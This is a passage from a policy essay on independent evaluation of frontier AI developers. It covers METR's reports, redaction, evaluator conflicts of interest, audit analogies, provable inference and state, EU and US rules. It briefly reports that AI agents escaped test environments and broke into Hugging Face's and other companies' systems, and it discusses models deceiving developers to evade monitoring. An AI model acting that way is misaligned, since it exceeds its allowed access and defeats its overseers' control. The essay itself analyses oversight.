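3. In April, the companies reviewed what METR wanted to publish and could redact specific claims.
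4. By mid-May, METR had put the approved material into one public report on the industry.

The four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts, collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also stated that, except where the report noted it, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, so the published evidence gives readers a fair idea of why METR reached its conclusions about these companies.

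Some of the evidence still depended on the companies' word. Each company confirmed that the model it had shared represented the most advanced one it had internally. METR had no obvious way to check this from outside, and a company could have made its risks look smaller by withholding a stronger model.

A company could also leave at any point without METR telling the public. This could bias the record even if every published sentence is true. Suppose 100 companies go through an exercise like this and 20 get a seriously bad private report. If half of those 20 withdraw and everyone else stays, the public sees serious problems at 10 of 90 companies, or about 11%, when the true figure is 20%. Readers of METR's report, which names four companies, can't tell whether a fifth took part and left.

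The option to withdraw could also affect evaluations of the companies that stay. An evaluator may soften a criticism to keep a company from leaving, even though the company has no formal control over the text.

There was a good reason to offer the option to withdraw, since the pilot was voluntary and companies with something to hide might otherwise have refused to join. A company that withdraws has still received a private report that could help it fix a problem. But future exercises could keep most of this benefit with less bias by letting companies leave freely before they see their results and announcing any later withdrawal. If companies won't accept being named, the evaluator could at least publish how many started and how many finished.

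### What a report needs to contain

An evaluator who writes "We had extensive access and found no serious concerns" could be describing two days of testing through an API or six months in the company's offices. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that outside access to companies produces useful results. Access only gives evaluators the chance to gather evidence. They may ask the wrong questions or lack the skill to interpret the answers, and readers can't tell unless the report explains what they did. Commenting on Anthropic's arrangement with METR in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

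Two proposals from 2025 cover most of what readers need. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, concerns the test itself and starts with chemical and biological benchmarks. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, concerns the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who carried it out and what they had access to. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing reports left out important context of this kind. Between them, the two proposals would have a report answer questions like these:

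- What danger does the test relate to, and which result would have changed the evaluators' conclusion?
- Which version of the model did they test, with which safeguards, tools and computing budget?
- How did they grade the answers, and how well did people do on the same tasks?
- What did they ask to see, and what did the company refuse?
- Who could change the report before publication, and did anyone else review it?

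Brundage and colleagues would also have evaluators report the level of assurance and the conditions under which their findings remain valid. For example, if evaluators tested a model without internet access, they should warn readers that their conclusions no longer apply once the company connects the model to the internet.

A more useful version of the invented break-in claim would be, "Two testers spent five days with the final model, without its filters, and it completed 6 of 40 tasks; the company refused our request to fine-tune it." Readers can see from this that the sample was small and the elicitation was incomplete. The company may look worse than it did in the vague version, so a reporting standard works best if every company has to follow it.

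Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions are material to their conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would also set a time limit on redaction, so that a company couldn't prevent publication by reviewing a report indefinitely.

Readers can use a statement about redactions to decide how to treat the rest of a report. Readers of METR's four-company report could mostly judge the argument for themselves, unlike readers of its November assessment of Anthropic. Such statements would be more informative if evaluators said whether the redacted evidence made them more or less worried, which would rarely reveal a trade secret.

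### When secrecy is justified

There are good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and have them share what they can, along with reasoned conclusions.

Evaluators also become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and spent a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. In its description of its methods, METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality.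 At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should nevertheless publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, she writes, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence instead of certifying claims. She expects three benefits from publishing it:

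- Companies could learn in detail how others handle a risk and try the same methods. They find it hard to share this privately, for social and legal reasons.
- Scientists outside the industry could help to set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees do from moving fast.
- Readers could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

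The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's November assessment. Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, but Anthropic made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. The conflict is smallest for safety methods, such as how a company investigates an alarm from its monitors. It is greatest for subjects like the pace of AI research, where the best evidence of danger is also evidence of what makes models improve.

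Brundage and colleagues put more weight on trusted experts. They argue that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. This at least lets someone besides the evaluator check the reasoning. But it gives outside scientists little information, and an evaluator's mistake could go unnoticed if no one with the full report has the expertise or incentive to find it.

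Cotra's position should be the default, with exceptions that depend on the effects of each disclosure. A working attack method or a customer's data should stay private, perhaps permanently. Evidence about training techniques, like Anthropic's forecasts, could be published once it no longer helps competitors. Success rates and the number of interviews seldom need to be withheld. Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and that some redactions are necessary. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code, and she thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could.

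### Proving a claim without revealing the secret

For a few claims, cryptography can let a company provide evidence while keeping its secrets. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company prove which model produced a response. Users can't tell from the response alone, because the company or an intermediary could have swapped in a cheaper model that writes equally well.

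In simplified form, the method has four steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment, c = Commit(w, r), a short code calculated from the model's weights w (the numbers it learned in training) and a random number r. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the company can't later find different weights that fit it.
2. A user sends a prompt x and receives a response y.
3. The company supplies a proof that it knows some w and r for which both c = Commit(w, r) and y = Model(w, x) are true.
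4. The user's computer checks the proof using only c, x and y.

FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a type of "zero knowledge" proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true. An evaluator who tested a model before release could publish the model's commitment alongside the results. Customers could then check that they were using the model the evaluator had tested, and the company would never have to show them its weights.

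The main obstacle to provable inference is cost. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. Proving a response that normally costs one cent to compute would add roughly 70 to 95 cents, so no company is likely to prove every response.

The company could instead prove that a random sample of its responses came from the right model. Proving one response in 1,000 would add about 7% to 10% to the cost of computing. By the rule of three, 300 valid proofs in a row would give 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of responses came from a different model. This works only if someone else chooses the sample after the company has sent the responses, since otherwise the company could use the right model only when it expected a check.

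A valid proof also establishes very little about safety. It shows which model answered, but that model could still be dangerous, and the company could be running others that it never committed to. The method works because a computer can check the calculation that produces a response. No proof of this kind can verify the interviews and the researchers' judgement of ambiguous records that METR's conclusions about Anthropic also depended on.

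## Who chooses, pays and checks the evaluators

When evaluators can't publish their best evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluators' judgement and will want to know who picked them, who pays them and what they would lose by giving bad news. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules. But she is right that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

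### How an evaluator can lose independence

An evaluator can come under pressure in several ways:

- **Payment.** An evaluator that lives on fees from the companies it assesses may lose a client by reporting bad news.
- **Choice.** A company can pick a lenient evaluator, or give a strict one a narrow assignment.
- **Future access.** Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to let it back in for the next model.
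- **Movement of staff.** The person writing the report may have just left the company, or may hope to work there.
- **Shared funders and social ties.** An evaluator's donors may own part of the company, and its staff may have friends or spouses there.

A company that chooses its evaluators and which reports to publish can bias the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of clearing it by mistake. If someone else picks one evaluator at random, the company has a 20% chance of a clean report. If the company can consult all five privately and publish only a favourable report, its chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent.

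A narrow assignment can have a similar effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how it matters who chooses and pays evaluators comes from pollution audits of factories. Under a scheme that began in 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat hired private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the regulator.

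They took 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for the new arrangement. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the 233 plants:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurement;
- technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements;
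- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests they picked numbers that would pass.

Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups and were more truthful under the new arrangement, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most.

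Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so the main result doesn't show how much random assignment or repeat measurements would achieve without the other. A government that copied only the cheapest part might benefit much less.

AI assessment shares the most important condition, since the companies mostly choose their evaluators and benefit from a good report. Other conditions are different:

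- Emissions have a unit and a legal limit, and a second technician can measure the same chimney. A second AI evaluator can rerun a benchmark, but can't easily repeat a judgement based on weeks of interviews.
- Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors for a lottery. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and few organisations able to assess them.
- The regulator could penalise or close a plant, which is probably why plants cleaned up once the reports became accurate. An AI company that gets a bad report from a voluntary assessment may face no penalty.

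The experiment is therefore strong evidence that choosing and paying one's own auditor can corrupt the results, but weaker evidence that the same remedy would work equally well for AI.

### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to it, as METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions, so the evaluators largely wrote the rules for themselves. Three of its clauses concern independence:

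- Under clause 2.2, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Under clause 2.3, the evaluator must publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest.
- Under clause 2.4, the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts. A checklist asks, among other things, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Evaluators can write very different policies under clause 2.3. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from frontier companies' employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to accept money from both. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves, and by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.

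That month, OpenAI named Transluce as one of its embedded assessors. Nearly a third of Transluce's income in the previous year had come from people at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. This doesn't show that Transluce will be unfair to OpenAI or lenient towards Anthropic. Readers can take the funding into account only because Transluce publishes the figures.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 18, 2026 goes further than AEF-1, with five conditions for evaluators who work inside companies:

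1. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Companies should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
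4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees doing similar work.

The letter allows a company to pay its evaluator a flat fee. The fee doesn't depend on the evaluator's findings, but the company's decision to renew the contract the next year might, which is why the condition on retaliation matters. Guaranteed funding would solve the problem, but Anthropic acknowledged on the day the letter appeared that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

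Anthropic made that admission when it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic itself says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Whether the partnership meets the letter's first condition depends on how much other business the two companies do together.

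### Loopholes and shared funders

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the whole structure is compromised. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell had a similar relationship with the groups overseeing them. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest: whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

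People involved with the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a list of its loopholes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

One loophole is that the checklist covers only simultaneous employment. Someone who left the company last month, or has an offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been discussing a job with the company. One contributor to METR's report on four companies had recently left OpenAI, one of the four.

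Clause 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company under assessment from controlling the assessor, but it doesn't bar the company's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor for OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. But he points out that American heart associations are stricter about such ties. They let a guideline panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

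He also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't deal with the pressure to protect future access.

The gap on employment is the clearest and the easiest to close, by asking about jobs in the past few years and any job talks. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own list of disclosures for the job talks, so METR had told its readers more than the checklist required. His argument about shared funders is harder to assess, because he has shown many connections but not that any of them changed a finding. In its November review of Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's public report had understated how much its research was speeding up, which one would not expect from a captured evaluator. Still, one critical review can't show how many other criticisms evaluators softened. Bak-Coleman is also right that perceptions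 matter, because the public can't inspect anyone's motives.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The post is angry and in places speculative. For example, Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, intended METR to receive a $10 million grant that came through a RAND programme, but admits to having no proof. Some of the other points are stronger. METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank can't do with its supervisor.

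METR discloses the free tokens it receives and says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. It would be hard to test a model without using it, but free use for general research is closer to a subsidy, and a company could withdraw it. METR has become stricter about accepting cash. An earlier forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

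### Politics and a small field

Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the top companies. Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on AI safety.

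Curi notes, for example, that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that he was on the board at the time, but leaves open whether he was already discussing the post.

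AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. The pool does seem small. One METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded a company that certifies AI agents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. By that standard, an evaluator that hired no one from the industry might be unable to do the job. But the shortage of experts doesn't make their conflicts of interest harmless, and it is a reason to disclose their ties and keep them off certain assessments.

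Embedding evaluators in companies could create new ties with company staff. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who are "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them away from staff wouldn't help. Rotating evaluators might help. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, and AI evaluators could move between companies in the same way, though they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

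### What each remedy would cost

No single remedy deals with every kind of pressure:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Payment and choice by the company | Public money, competition with industry salaries, political pressure |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one client | Companies may still influence the fund together |
| Random assignment | Choice of a lenient evaluator | Needs several qualified teams, which must keep learning new systems |
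| Several evaluators at once | One team's mistakes or loyalties | More staff and more people with secrets; little gain if they share funders and methods |
| Cooling-off periods | Movement of staff | Fewer available experts |
| Inspection of evaluators | Careless or biased work, whatever the cause | Needs legal powers, expert inspectors and access to confidential evidence |

Government evaluators can have legal powers that nonprofits lack, but the government decides how independent they are, and the American centre no longer publishes its research. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will further weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit private auditors, assign them to companies and collect fees from the industry.

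This is close to the arrangement in Gujarat, except that the fees would be opt-in, while the plants in Gujarat could not opt out of an audit. If a company can leave whenever it dislikes its assigned auditor, it regains much of the power that assignment was meant to remove.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. No single company could then punish an evaluator by ending its contract. But the companies might all prefer a lenient evaluator, so people outside the industry should decide who gets the money.

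Cooling-off periods can exclude relatively little expertise if they apply only to particular assessments. A former OpenAI employee barred from assessing OpenAI for two years could still assess other companies, although any OpenAI shares they hold would be a conflict of interest there too. Barring them from all evaluation work would waste scarce expertise.

### Inspecting the inspectors

Accounting offers the best-known model for checking auditors. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it emerged that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. The law also stopped auditors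 from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required a one-year cooling-off period for auditors moving to senior financial jobs at a client.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors, though a committee of the company's board must now do it. The reform kept the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues removed and relied on inspections to limit the damage. The results are mixed. In 2023, after two decades of inspections, the oversight board's inspectors still found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

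An equivalent body for AI would reopen a sample of assessments, read the unredacted evidence and check whether the conclusions follow from it. Its power to deter bias would depend on how often it catches biased evaluators. If inspectors reopen one assessment in five and detect half of the softened reports among them, an evaluator who softens a report has a 10% chance of being caught. To deter that evaluator, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain from softening the report. Losing accreditation would probably be enough for an organisation that only does evaluations, but might matter much less to a large consultancy.

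The EU has started on a simpler version. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence from the developer's management, money and operations. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July 2026. Such a score could keep out evaluators who are unqualified or have obvious conflicts of interest, but somebody would still have to recheck the work to find out whether a well-qualified evaluator had been too lenient with a company.

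## What companies and governments do with the findings

Even a well-qualified, independent evaluator can't make a company act on a bad result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by a research centre at Harvard, looks at how often companies and governments respond. Its four authors began with 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, which the authors narrowed down in two steps:

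- They kept 211 adverse findings that were based on evidence about an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.
- Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the authors had set in advance.

They then searched for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

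The record for governments is little better. Of the 211 findings, 40 (19%) had documented policy uptake, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### What the missing responses mean

The 86% covers only what companies have made public, and they may have done more in private. A company might fix a weakness without announcing it, because doing so could tell attackers where to look in older versions. It might report improved filters in a system card without saying who found the problem. Evaluators also often warn a company before they publish. METR gave four companies private recommendations in the spring of 2026, and outsiders can't count how many the companies followed.

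The true response rate could therefore be much higher than the documented one. Companies publicly answered 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. If they also privately dealt with a tenth of the other 154, the true rate would be 22%, and if they dealt with half, it would be 57%. The count gives no reason to prefer either figure.

The 25 documented responses also have a weakness, since a company can announce a fix that doesn't work or credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned.

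The study is much stronger evidence that the public can't check what companies do with findings. This matters because companies say they invite evaluators in partly to build trust. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists fostering trust among its reasons, along with protecting against blind spots. Fixing a problem without telling the public helps with blind spots but gives outsiders no new reason to trust the company.

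In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 after an uncertain result from its own tests. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, expressed doubt that even companies' own test results would change their safeguards or release decisions much, and Anthropic's decision is a clear counterexample. But Anthropic had a written rule for handling uncertain results, and most outside findings aren't covered by such a rule.

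Retesting would show whether a company had fixed a problem, whatever it said in public. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company send a written record of what it did about a finding, and why, to both the evaluator and the body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the system and check whether the fix had introduced new faults. Charnock and colleagues recommend that when evaluators work inside a company, a named senior employee be accountable for the response to their findings. The company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress. Serious concerns that it left unresolved would go to its board, and to a government body if the board did nothing.

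### A warning and an incident at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI apparently ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to a New York Times report that Duball cites in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. After the break-in, the company acted within days. It paused a large training run, let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and promised outside evaluators much deeper access.

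In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The company then cut frontier training off from the live internet and had its strongest models continually probe the containment. It also built a central control that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

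OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a developer can stop its most valuable work for eleven days and resume with different safeguards. It is weaker evidence about how developers respond to outside evaluations, because an incident at the company triggered the pause and OpenAI alone decided when to end it. Managers can more easily put off responding to a finding in a report than to an incident, because the finding describes harm that might happen.

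### What the rules require

Several governments now have rules that apply once a company has a worrying result. Their status at the beginning of December 2026 was as follows:

| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
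| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Company disclosure statements from January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
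| White House testing framework | Final since August 2026; voluntary | None made public | None made public |
| White House accord | Signed on September 29, 2026; voluntary | None announced | None announced |

In all three states, a company has only 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Governor Newsom signed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025 (New York Law Journal, 2025). New York's governor signed the final text of that state's version, the RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template.

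The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act contains no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

### A bad result under the state laws

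Suppose a company finds, just before release, that a new model has crossed the company's threshold for help with cyberattacks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will treat this in nearly the same way. Both will require a large developer to publish a summary of the assessment and its results by the day it deploys the model, and to follow its published safety framework. Both will also prohibit the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

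Neither act lets an official stop the release because of what the test found. The company's own framework determines whether it has to delay the model or add safeguards. If the framework rules out release until certain protections are in place, releasing the model without them is a violation. If the framework promises only "appropriate" measures, the attorney general has much less to enforce.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria and found that companies keep discretion over major steps such as pausing. Laws that punish a company for breaking its own promises also give it a reason to promise less. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. In principle, it could loosen a rule, release a model,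 and explain the change several weeks later.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Under both acts, a "critical safety incident" includes:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the acts define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
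- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An agent that broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone, and did less than $1 billion in damage, would count only under the last of these. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents in the Hugging Face case deceived OpenAI or simply found a gap. Developers don't have to report a dangerous test result if no incident occurs, although large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

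Illinois adds the annual audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies as the main difference from the other two states. The auditor may see unredacted information and must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials may also receive only a redacted version.

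*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that these audits check companies against their own standards. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak framework perfectly. The act also doesn't require the company to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Still, a report that documents a broken promise gives the attorney general evidence for a penalty. Officials in California and New York will have to find such evidence some other way.

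The penalties are small for companies of this size. A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. State penalties can add up over repeated violations, and bad publicity may cost a company more than the fine.

Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois and New York acts, but people can still sue under older laws. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer fraud law over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs argue that the company can't use its models' autonomy as a defense. If a court agrees, companies will have a financial reason to act on warnings about their agents, regardless of what they commit to in their safety frameworks.

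### The White House's arrangements

The federal government relies on companies to cooperate. In a June 2026 order, President Trump asked them to show the government powerful new models before releasing them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the framework for testing these models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics, or the date on which companies would start using the framework.

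The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested it under freedom-of-information law, then sued, and received 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

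Governments have reasons to keep some details of their tests secret, since a company that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them. But officials could publish which kinds of result would lead them to object, who makes that decision, and what they would ask a company to do, without revealing any questions. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether failing a government test has any consequence.

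In the accord of September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems, and accept outside assessment. A board-level committee at each company would review reports on its controls, so the findings would at least reach people with authority over the chief executive. Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

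### The EU's powers and their first use

The EU's AI Act comes closest to turning a finding into a binding order. The Commission can demand information from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it has serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, which gives outside researchers a way to reach the regulator that the American state laws don't offer.

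The code of practice sets out what a company should do before the Commission gets involved. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators for model evaluations, with some exceptions. They also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they judge the risks unacceptable, they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, then assess the risks again. Signatories therefore have a duty to respond to findings, though the company makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

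The Commission has used its new powers cautiously so far. Four months after they took effect, the two most prominent cases had not yet reached the formal stage. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). On December 4, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

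That is not especially slow for a regulator building its first case. A more serious problem is that the AI Act may not cover these cases. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission has only weak powers over models still in testing, including those that caused these incidents, despite its strong powers over models on the market.

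### What drug approval would add

The Belfer Center compares AI evaluation with oversight in other industries, including food, energy, transport and finance. Drug regulation is the clearest case of evidence leading to a binding decision. In the United States, it works roughly like this:

1. Before a company tries a new drug on people, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to object.
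2. The company runs trials in stages, usually starting with a few dozen people and ending with hundreds or thousands.
3. It applies for approval and has to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, from well-controlled studies, along with evidence that it is safe for its intended use.
4. FDA staff examine the data, often in about ten months for a standard review. If they refuse approval, the company can't sell the drug.
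5. After approval, the agency can order further studies, require warnings or withdraw the drug.

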